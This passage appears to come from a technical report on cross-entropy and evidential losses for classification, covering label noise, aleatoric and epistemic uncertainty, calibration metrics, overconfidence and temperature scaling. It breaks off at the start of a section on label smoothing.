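# Cross-entropy and evidential losses for classification under noisy labels and uncertain predictions

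## Class probabilities, wrong labels and kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters set by training on labeled examples. Training uses a loss function, usually cross-entropy, to measure how badly a prediction fits its label. A network trained with cross-entropy can fit wrong labels, and it can assign high probability to wrong predictions. Some researchers have therefore modified the loss so that wrong labels count for less. Others use evidential losses, a family that dates from 2018, which train the network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution) instead of a single set of probabilities. The width of this distribution is meant to reflect how little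 evidence the network has for its prediction, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### From an input to class probabilities

For K classes, the last layer of a network produces K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K. A logit can be any real number, negative ones included, so logits are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

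Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every score positive, then divides by the total so that the scores sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0, however, raises the first probability to 0.87 without changing the ranking of the classes, so a network can become more confident without changing its predicted class.

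With two classes, one logit z is enough. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns it into the probability of the first class, and the second class gets the remainder. This is equivalent to softmax with the second logit fixed at zero. Sigmoids are also used when several classes can apply at once, as with a photograph that shows both a dog and a ball. Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish this multi-label case, where each class has its own independent probability, from the multi-class case, where exactly one class is correct and the probabilities must sum to one. Most of what follows concerns the multi-class case.

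Training labels are usually one-hot vectors, which have an entry for each of the K classes, with a 1 at the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. With ten classes, the label for the third is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A one-hot label represents the recorded class as completely certain, even if the annotator was unsure.

Training aims for a low expected loss over all the inputs and labels that might occur. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call this quantity the risk and point out that a learner can only work with an estimate of it, the average loss over the training examples. The training procedure repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes the average loss on that batch, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. The loss is computed from the recorded labels, whether or not they match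 the true classes.

To see what a loss is really steering towards, it helps to imagine unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. The prediction p for each input x can then be chosen on its own, to make

η_1(x) · loss(p, 1) + … + η_K(x) · loss(p, K)

as small as possible. Here η(x) is the label distribution, the true probability of each class given x, and the p that wins is the population optimum. It depends on the loss. Take an input whose label distribution is (0.7, 0.3). Under a loss of 1 for picking the wrong class and 0 for picking the right one, any prediction that ranks the first class on top is as good as any other, be it (0.51, 0.49) or (0.99, 0.01). Other losses, cross-entropy among them, have exactly (0.7, 0.3) as their optimum.

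### Wrong labels and the transition matrix

Good labels are expensive. Cheaper ones come from paid non-experts online or from the text around an image on a web page, and even specialists make errors on hard cases. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim et al., 2020) gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets. The upper figure matches the estimate in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) for Clothing1M, a dataset of one million images from shopping websites in 14 classes.

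The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. In the simplest model, symmetric noise, the recorded label is wrong with probability τ, and each of the other K − 1 classes is equally likely to replace the true one. Papers do not always define it the same way. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of ways to correct noisy labels, describes the replacement as a draw that includes the true class, but its formula leaves the true class out. With ten classes, the same nominal rate of 40% leaves 64% of labels correct if the draw includes the true class and 60% if it doesn't. This report excludes the true class throughout.

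Class-dependent noise lets the error rates differ from class to class. A dog is more likely to end up labelled as a cat than as a fish. All the rates fit into a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the chance that true class i is recorded as class j; each row sums to one. The probability of seeing label j on an input is then the sum, over every class i that the input might truly belong to, of η_i(x) times T_ij. In matrix form:

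η̃(x) = Tᵀ η(x)

where η̃(x) is the noisy label distribution. Suppose annotators record 30% of dogs as cats and make no other mistakes. An image that is certainly a dog has a noisy label distribution of 0.3 cat and 0.7 dog. A blurred image that is equally likely to be either comes out as 0.65 cat and 0.35 dog, since all of the cat half and 30% of the dog half end up under "cat". Readers who go on to the original papers should check which way round the indices run: *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) defines T with rows and columns swapped, in which case the transpose disappears from the equation.

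Both models assume that every example of a class has the same risk of a wrong label, but real mistakes cluster on hard examples. Under input-dependent noise, the error rates vary with x, so a single matrix can't describe them. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced such noise by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label them. As contrast drops, a dog's fur and snout disappear, and the remaining silhouette looks like a black cat. Speckle fills in the open top of a handwritten 4 until it looks like a 9. Two popular training methods for noisy labels failed on this noise in ways they did not when the errors came from unreliable raters at comparable rates. Results obtained under symmetric noise may therefore not hold under input-dependent noise, even at the same error rate.

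Open-set noise violates a different assumption of the framework, that every example's true class is among the K classes. For example, a photograph of a tractor might be labelled "horse" in a dataset of animals. No row of T describes tractors, and none of the K labels would be correct.

One example will recur in later sections. There are ten classes, the true class of every input is certain, and the labels carry 40% symmetric noise. For an input of the first class:

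η = (1, 0, 0, …, 0)
η̃ = (0.6, 0.044, 0.044, …, 0.044)

The recorded label is correct with probability 0.6, and each of the nine wrong classes is recorded with probability 0.4 / 9, or about 0.044. The 0.4 error rate is close to the Clothing1M estimate, so it is high but plausible. Spreading the errors evenly is artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic short, and the theory of noise-tolerant losses is simplest in this case.

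### Randomness and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the two standard kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a flipped coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from variation in the outcome itself and remains even with unlimited data. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information, such as a dictionary entry, should remove it.

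A softmax output of (0.5, 0.5) doesn't distinguish the coin from the word. The difference may not matter to someone who has to bet immediately, but it matters a lot to someone who can wait, ask an expert or collect more examples, because doing so would help with the word but not with the coin. Evidential losses are supposed to let a model represent this difference.

Label noise looks much more like the coin. Valdenegro-Toro classifies incorrect labels as data uncertainty, another name for aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds jointly, gives label noise as an example of randomness that further samples from the same source do not reduce. In the ten-class example, the next recorded label would still have a 40% chance of being wrong after a million more labels had been collected.

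That answer holds for the recorded label, but users normally care about the true class, which is not random in the example. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, work through the two-class case. A model trained on noisy labels learns the true probability of the positive class, plus the probability of a false positive label, minus the probability of a false negative one. If a patient has a 0.9 chance of a disease and annotators flip 20% of labels in either direction, the model's estimate approaches 0.9 + 0.02 − 0.18 = 0.74. Gruber and colleagues treat the gap between 0.74 and 0.9 as model uncertainty, which is epistemic, even though more data from the same annotators does not shrink it. They also note that a model that accounts for differences between individual labellers could reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

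The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the question and on what one can measure, and several authors doubt how far it can be relied on. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. The proof uses a case in which all the training data come from a region that carries no information about the input in question, so more data from that region doesn't help, although one label from the right place would resolve the uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cite experiments in which scores meant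 to capture aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as scores meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty are still different, but a score labelled "epistemic" needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### How to test a confidence or an uncertainty score

The first test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that turn out right. Of all the predictions a network makes with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the shortfall. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For 1,000 invented predictions:

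| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0200 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.0700 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.0975. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the network is overconfident. The network is slightly underconfident in the two lowest bins.

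ECE has known defects. It depends on the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. With one big bin, the same predictions score 0.0825, because underconfidence in some predictions cancels overconfidence in others. A network can also get a perfect ECE with uninformative confidences. The one in the table is right 64.5% of the time, so if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.645, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad.

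A calibration figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test labels were clean. In the ten-class example, a network that reproduces η̃ exactly always picks the true class, with confidence 0.6. Its predictions match the recorded labels 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated against those labels, but they match the true classes every time, which gives an ECE of 0.4 against the true classes.

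Selective prediction tests whether a score ranks predictions usefully. The system withholds every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, perhaps passing those cases to a person, and accuracy is measured on the rest. In the table, answering every case gives an accuracy of 64.5%. Withholding predictions with confidence below 0.6 leaves 70% of the cases, with an accuracy of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves half the cases, with an accuracy of 81%. Plotting the error rate against the share of cases answered, for every threshold, gives a risk–coverage curve. Selective prediction doesn't help the cheating network, because its constant confidence of 0.645 can't rank its predictions.

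Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs of a kind absent from the training data, for which every answer the network can give is wrong. The tester mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checks whether the unfamiliar ones receive higher uncertainty. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly picked unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly picked familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

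Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The spread of the predicted probabilities separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.97. This is an easy test because clothes look nothing like digits, and inputs that resemble the training data are much harder to detect. Even so, some garments received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received high uncertainty.

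AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a network can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a network with well-calibrated confidence on familiar data can still be confidently wrong once the inputs change.

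## How binary and categorical cross-entropy work

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the recorded label. If the recorded class is c, the categorical version for K classes is

L = −log p_c = −(y_1 log p_1 + … + y_K log p_K)

where y_1 to y_K are the entries of the one-hot label and log is the natural logarithm. All terms but one vanish, because every entry except y_c is zero. The longer form also works for labels that spread their weight over several classes, for instance when annotators disagree.

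The binary version needs only one probability p, that of the first class, and a label y that is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In both versions, a probability of 1 for the recorded label gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69.

### Where the formulas come from

Both losses follow from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the labels are independent of each other given the inputs, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of their individual probabilities. For example, if a network gives the recorded labels of three examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the probability of all three labels together is 0.108.

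With a million examples the product would be too small for a computer to store. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters unchanged, because the logarithm rises whenever its argument does. Reversing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and dividing by the number of examples gives an average:

(0.105 + 0.511 + 1.609) / 3 = 0.742

This is the average cross-entropy. The one badly predicted label accounts for 72% of the total.

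The binary loss is the two-class case of the categorical one. With two logits, softmax gives

p_1 = exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)))

where the second step divides top and bottom by exp(z_1). The result is the sigmoid of the logit difference z_1 − z_2, so the two losses agree on every example.

### The gradient

Training needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. Substituting the softmax formula into −log p_c gives

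L = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_c

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exponentials, which is p_k. The second term contributes −1 if k is the recorded class and nothing otherwise. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

or p − y for the whole vector. In the binary case, the derivative is likewise the predicted probability minus the label. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

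| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |
| Gradient if the label is class 1 | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.41 |
| Gradient if the label is class 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.910 | 2.41 |

Gradient descent raises the logit of the recorded class and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. If the label is class 3, a step of size one applied directly to the logits changes them to 1.335, 0.755 and 0.910, which raises the probability of class 3 from 0.090 to 0.295. In a real network, the step changes the parameters, which affect the logits of many inputs at once.

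No finite logits make p exactly equal to a one-hot y, so the gradient on a single example never reaches zero, which is one source of overconfidence. Over many labels for the same input, however, y averages to the label distribution η, so the average gradient is p − η, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the label distribution.

### Why the population optimum is the label distribution

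The loss is convex in the logits (it has no false minima), so a zero average gradient already identifies the optimum. Another proof, which also measures the cost of missing the optimum, starts from the expected cross-entropy for one input:

−Σ η_k log p_k = −Σ η_k log η_k + Σ η_k log(η_k / p_k)

The first term on the right is the entropy of η, which depends only on how mixed the labels are. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from η to p, or KL for short. To see that KL is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_k / η_k for each class with η_k above zero gives

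−KL = Σ η_k log(p_k / η_k) ≤ Σ (p_k − η_k) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the η_k sum to one and the p_k for the same classes sum to at most one. Equality requires p_k = η_k for each of these classes, so the population optimum is p = η.

For the label distribution (0.7, 0.3), the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy, 0.611. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) raises the expected loss by 0.082, (0.9, 0.1) by 0.154, and (0.99, 0.01) by 0.778. The last two predictions rank the classes correctly, yet (0.99, 0.01) has by far the highest expected loss. The proof holds for any label distribution, so with noisy labels the optimal prediction is η̃.

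### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Cross-entropy is strictly proper by the proof above. A penalty of 1 − p_c is improper. For example, if labels are distributed as (0.7, 0.3), its expected value is lowest when the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the first class.

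Brier's own rule was squared error. For K classes, the Brier score is

(p_1 − y_1)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

and its expected value is Σ (p_k − η_k)² + Σ η_k(1 − η_k). Only the first sum depends on the prediction, and it is zero exactly when p = η, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.18 if the label is class 1 and 1.33 if it is class 3. It can't exceed 2, a value it reaches when the network is certain of a wrong class.

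Cross-entropy and the Brier score have the same optimum, so they would lead to the same predictions with unlimited data and a fully flexible network. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect predictions differently, however much data there is. Suppose the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1), one network predicts (0.999, 0.001) and another predicts (0.75, 0.25). The first has the lower excess Brier score (0.020 versus 0.045), but the second has the lower excess cross-entropy (0.072 versus 0.367), because cross-entropy is much more sensitive to a probability that is far too close to zero.

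Cross-entropy and the Brier score also train a network differently. With a softmax output, the Brier gradient for the recorded class's logit contains the factor p_c, the predicted probability of that class, so it shrinks when the network is confidently wrong. If the logits are 10, 0 and 0 and the label is class 3, both losses push the third logit up, but the size of the gradient is almost exactly 1 for cross-entropy and about 0.0002 for the Brier score. Training with the Brier score therefore corrects confident mistakes much more slowly, but a wrong label also has less influence on a network that already has the right answer.

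### No upper bound

Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of the recorded label approaches zero. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at 0.000001. A few such examples can dominate the average loss, whether the network or the label is wrong. The loss grows slowly in terms of the logits, though. When another class is far ahead, the loss is roughly the gap between its logit and that of the recorded class, and no entry of the gradient with respect to the logits exceeds 1 in absolute value.

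Many guarantees about performance on unseen data assume a maximum loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), a paper on such guarantees, notes that a positive lower limit on the softmax probabilities bounds the loss. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a simple way to set this limit by mixing a small share α of the uniform distribution into every prediction, so that p_k becomes (1 − α)p_k + α/K. The loss then can't exceed log(K/α). With ten classes and α = 0.01, the maximum loss is 6.9, but the network can no longer predict a probability below 0.001.

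### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant a to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels in the division. K − 1 differences are therefore enough to determine all K probabilities. For the same reason, the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the logits sum to zero, so a gradient step taken directly on the logits leaves their sum unchanged.

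Another design preserves the overall level of the logits by applying a separate sigmoid to each one and summing K binary losses, one for whether the input belongs to each class. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the sigmoids give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11. Lowering all three logits by 5 gives 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, as if the input belonged to none of the classes, whereas softmax still gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When exactly one class is correct, the population optimum of the K binary losses is η_k for each class, so the probabilities sum to one at the optimum, but they need not do so elsewhere.

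Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, trained image classifiers on MNIST with different starting values for the biases, the constants in the last layer that shift each logit. Without a penalty on large biases, the average bias of softmax networks ended almost exactly where it started, anywhere from 0 to 10. With K binary losses, the biases settled at values that separated the scores of correct classes from those of incorrect ones, whatever the starting point.

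The same team also compared the losses on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, by training three existing networks further. The K binary losses gave slightly higher accuracy on all three, at 77.1% against 76.7%, 78.9% against 78.5%, and 79.2% against 78.6%. The gap was much larger on a stricter measure, which uses a single threshold for all images to separate the scores of correct and incorrect classes. On this measure, the first network scored 66.9% with the binary losses and 34.5% with softmax. Li and colleagues had expected this advantage because softmax training does little to make scores comparable between images. The overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards, seems to matter little for picking the best class within an image. It matters more for evidential losses, which use the size of the outputs to represent the amount of evidence.

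### Does low cross-entropy guarantee few errors?

Users often care about the error rate, but training can't minimise it directly because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted class unchanged, which gives no gradient. Cross-entropy is used as a surrogate, meaning a substitute that is easier to minimise. Its quality as a surrogate depends on how the excess error, which is the error rate minus the lowest achievable error rate, relates to the excess cross-entropy.

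For a fully flexible network, a short argument gives an answer. Suppose class m is the most probable for some input but the network predicts class h. The excess error is η_m − η_h. Since the network ranks h at least as high as m, p_h ≥ p_m, and so

η_m − η_h ≤ (η_m − p_m) + (p_h − η_h)

Neither bracket can exceed the total variation distance TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that η and p give to any set of classes. The excess error is therefore at most 2 TV. Pinsker's inequality, which *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* uses for cross-entropy, puts KL at 2 TV² or more. Combining the two, and averaging over inputs, gives

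excess error ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

If the excess cross-entropy is 0.02, the excess error is at most 20 percentage points, and if it is 0.005, the excess error is at most 10. Halving this bound requires cutting the excess cross-entropy to a quarter.

In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved the first bounds of this kind for cross-entropy that also hold when the network can represent only a limited set of functions, H. They call these H-consistency bounds. The bounds contain an extra term, the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest expected loss of any single function in H and the expected loss if the best function in H could be chosen separately for each input. When the gap is zero, as it is for a fully flexible network, the bound reduces to the square-root formula. Otherwise, some excess error may remain even when the excess cross-entropy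 is zero.

They also proved that the exact bound, which the square root closely approximates, can't be improved. The worst cases are near-ties. If the label distribution is (0.55, 0.45) and the network puts the second class very slightly ahead, the excess error is 0.10 while the excess cross-entropy is only 0.005. A small excess error doesn't guarantee a small excess cross-entropy, however. A network that predicts (0.99, 0.01) for a label distribution of (0.7, 0.3) has no excess error but a large excess cross-entropy.

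Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) then showed in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that the square root is the exact rate for a broad class of smooth losses, including all those commonly used to train multi-class networks. Losses made of straight pieces, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines (an older type of classifier), have a linear bound, so halving the excess loss halves the bound on the error, but their corners make them harder to minimise. Many researchers believed that no smooth convex loss could have a linear bound.

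*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) disproved this by constructing convex, smooth losses with linear bounds, though they need a special rule for turning scores into predictions. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gave explicit formulas for losses that work with the usual rule of picking the highest score. In the two-class version, the loss is a straight line for scores between −1 and 1 and a smooth curve outside that range. The straight section keeps the slope constant near a tie, whereas cross-entropy flattens out around its optimum. Mohri and Zhong checked the rates by calculating the excess error and excess loss exactly for label probabilities between 0.5001 and 0.6. The excess error shrank in proportion to the excess of the new loss, but only as the square root of the excess cross-entropy. When they narrowed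 the straight section almost to nothing, the square-root rate returned.

The new loss changes what the score means. With its logistic version, the optimal score for a class with probability 0.55 is 1.2, which an ordinary sigmoid would convert to 0.77. Recovering the probability requires subtracting 1 from the score's magnitude before applying the sigmoid.

A better rate does not ensure a better classifier, either. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a longer treatment of these bounds, places all the losses tested in one family, since each is a function of the recorded label's softmax probability:

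| Loss | Bound | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-exponential, (1 − p_c) / p_c | Square root | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| Cross-entropy, −log p_c | Square root | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, 2(1 − √p_c) | Square root | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| Mean absolute error, 1 − p_c | Linear | 90.4% | 9.0% |

Mean absolute error has the best rate but by far the worst result on the 100-class dataset. Its bound multiplies the excess loss by the number of classes, so the guarantee is weak when there are many classes. The loss is also hard to minimise with a deep network. Cross-entropy performed best on both datasets despite its slower rate.

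## Why cross-entropy produces overconfident predictions

With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy would predict the label distribution for each input and so be calibrated. But a real training set usually contains each input only once, with one label. If an input has the label distribution (0.7, 0.3), its recorded label is either the first class or the second, and in both cases the loss on that example is lowest when the network gives the recorded class a probability of 1. A network flexible enough to fit every training example can therefore lower its training loss by moving its predictions away from the label distribution.

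### How the logits keep growing

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged but changes the loss:

| Logits | Probability of class 1 | Loss if the label is class 1 | Loss if the label is class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on correct predictions and, beyond some point, raises it on wrong ones. Misclassified training examples therefore limit the size of the logits. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, that limit disappears, and the training loss approaches zero only as the logits go to infinity.

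The network still gets some new inputs wrong, so greater confidence can increase its loss on them. Suppose a two-class network is right on all its training examples and 80% of new ones, and the gap between its two logits is the same for every input. With a gap of 1.39, its confidence is 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated on new inputs. Widening the gap to 5 cuts the training loss from 0.22 to 0.007, but it raises the confidence to 0.993 and the expected loss on new inputs from 0.50 to 1.01.

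If gradient descent acts directly on the gap g, then g grows at a rate of one minus the probability of the recorded class, which is roughly exp(−g) when g is large. The gap then grows slowly, like the logarithm of the training time, so going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed this process for linear classifiers on separable data, which some linear classifier can sort without error. The scale of the weights grows forever, while their direction slowly converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the closest training examples (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Late training can thus improve the boundary, and with it the accuracy, even while the growing scale makes the loss on new data worse. Soudry and colleagues extended the result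 to deep networks only in a restricted setting, but the same pattern appears in practice.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2026

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to the problem. The study measured ECE, using 15 bins, for image classifiers trained on six datasets and text classifiers trained on four. Most networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer residual network reached 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had increased more than its accuracy.

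Guo and colleagues then varied the training set-up and found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network during training) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have shown causation, but one training run closely fits the account above. Late in that run, the test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test set rose.

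More recent work has found the same pattern in other kinds of network. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked ECE during the training of a residual network, a vision transformer and Llama 3 8B, an open language model that they fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The fully fine-tuned Llama model correctly answered 81.3% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, but its ECE was 17.2%, slightly worse than the worst result from 2017.

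Large pretrained image classifiers can instead be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the newer networks were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Corruptions such as noise and blur made the older networks more overconfident. The ECE of the newer ones fell, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offset some of their underconfidence.

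Hekler and colleagues name pretraining data, architecture, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not isolate which is responsible. Pretraining data probably matters, since the robustness disappeared when they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on medical images. Cross-entropy therefore does not always produce overconfidence. How overconfident a network becomes depends on how long it trains after fitting its examples and on what else in the training keeps the logits small.

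### High confidence far from the training data

Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem from miscalibration on familiar ones. For example, a two-class network with one input x and the logit z = 2x might be trained on values of x between −1 and 1. At x = 1, it gives the first class a probability of 0.88, which may be correct. At x = 10, it gives a probability of 0.999999998, although no training example was near that value.

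Many deep networks behave the same way. Their hidden units often use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input. Along almost any straight line, each logit eventually becomes linear and stays linear. Unless the leading logits have the same slope, the gap between them then grows with distance and the softmax confidence approaches 1. Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2020 method that reduces confidence far from the data by treating the last layer's weights as uncertain.

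The expected loss gives no weight to inputs that never occur in training, so the population optimum doesn't determine what the network should predict for them. ECE on familiar data doesn't test those predictions either. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, argue that familiar and unfamiliar inputs require different estimates. For example, if the only observation belongs to class 1, the unbiased estimate of that class's probability is 1, while a uniform prior gives 2/3. The second estimate is biased but much more sensible when data are scarce, and the bias fades as data accumulate.

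They also tested six methods on three artificial two-class datasets. All were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data, but none of the four deep-learning methods, which included an evidential network, gave consistently uncertain predictions far from it. Three small datasets can't show whether this holds for image or language models, but Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs. One method they tested, which limits the gaps between logits, cut ECE on Tiny-ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.4%, but it lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.82 in detection tests with CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs.

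### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy leaves training alone and divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities. With T = 3, the logits 6, 3 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.95 to 0.665. To fit T, one freezes the trained network, computes its logits on a held-out validation set, and picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy. The network's predictions disagree with some validation labels, so logits that are too large raise the cross-entropy there, unlike on the training set. At the best T, the average logit of the recorded class over the validation set equals the average of the probability-weighted mean logit, p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K.

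Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% in a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction, which multiplied the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the validation set and raised ECE to 25.5%. Much of the miscalibration evidently came from the overall scale of the logits. Temperature scaling can also correct underconfident networks, which need a temperature below 1. Hekler and colleagues used it this way to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

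Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it neither adds nor corrects mistakes. With two classes, it also keeps the ranking of predictions by confidence, so it can't improve selective prediction. Because it uses the same T for every input, the confidence in the example with z = 2x still approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed T.

A temperature that suits familiar data may be wrong once the data change. On heavily corrupted images, every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling added 1.8 percentage points to its ECE at the second-highest level of corruption and 3.4 at the highest, probably because the correction removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of corruption.

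Wrong labels in the validation set also distort calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods align confidence with whatever single labels the calibration set contains. If the validation labels in the ten-class example are as noisy as the training labels, the fitted temperature will lower the confidence of a network that is never wrong towards 0.6.

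### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training target instead. It mixes the one-hot label y with the uniform distribution, using a smoothing rate ε:

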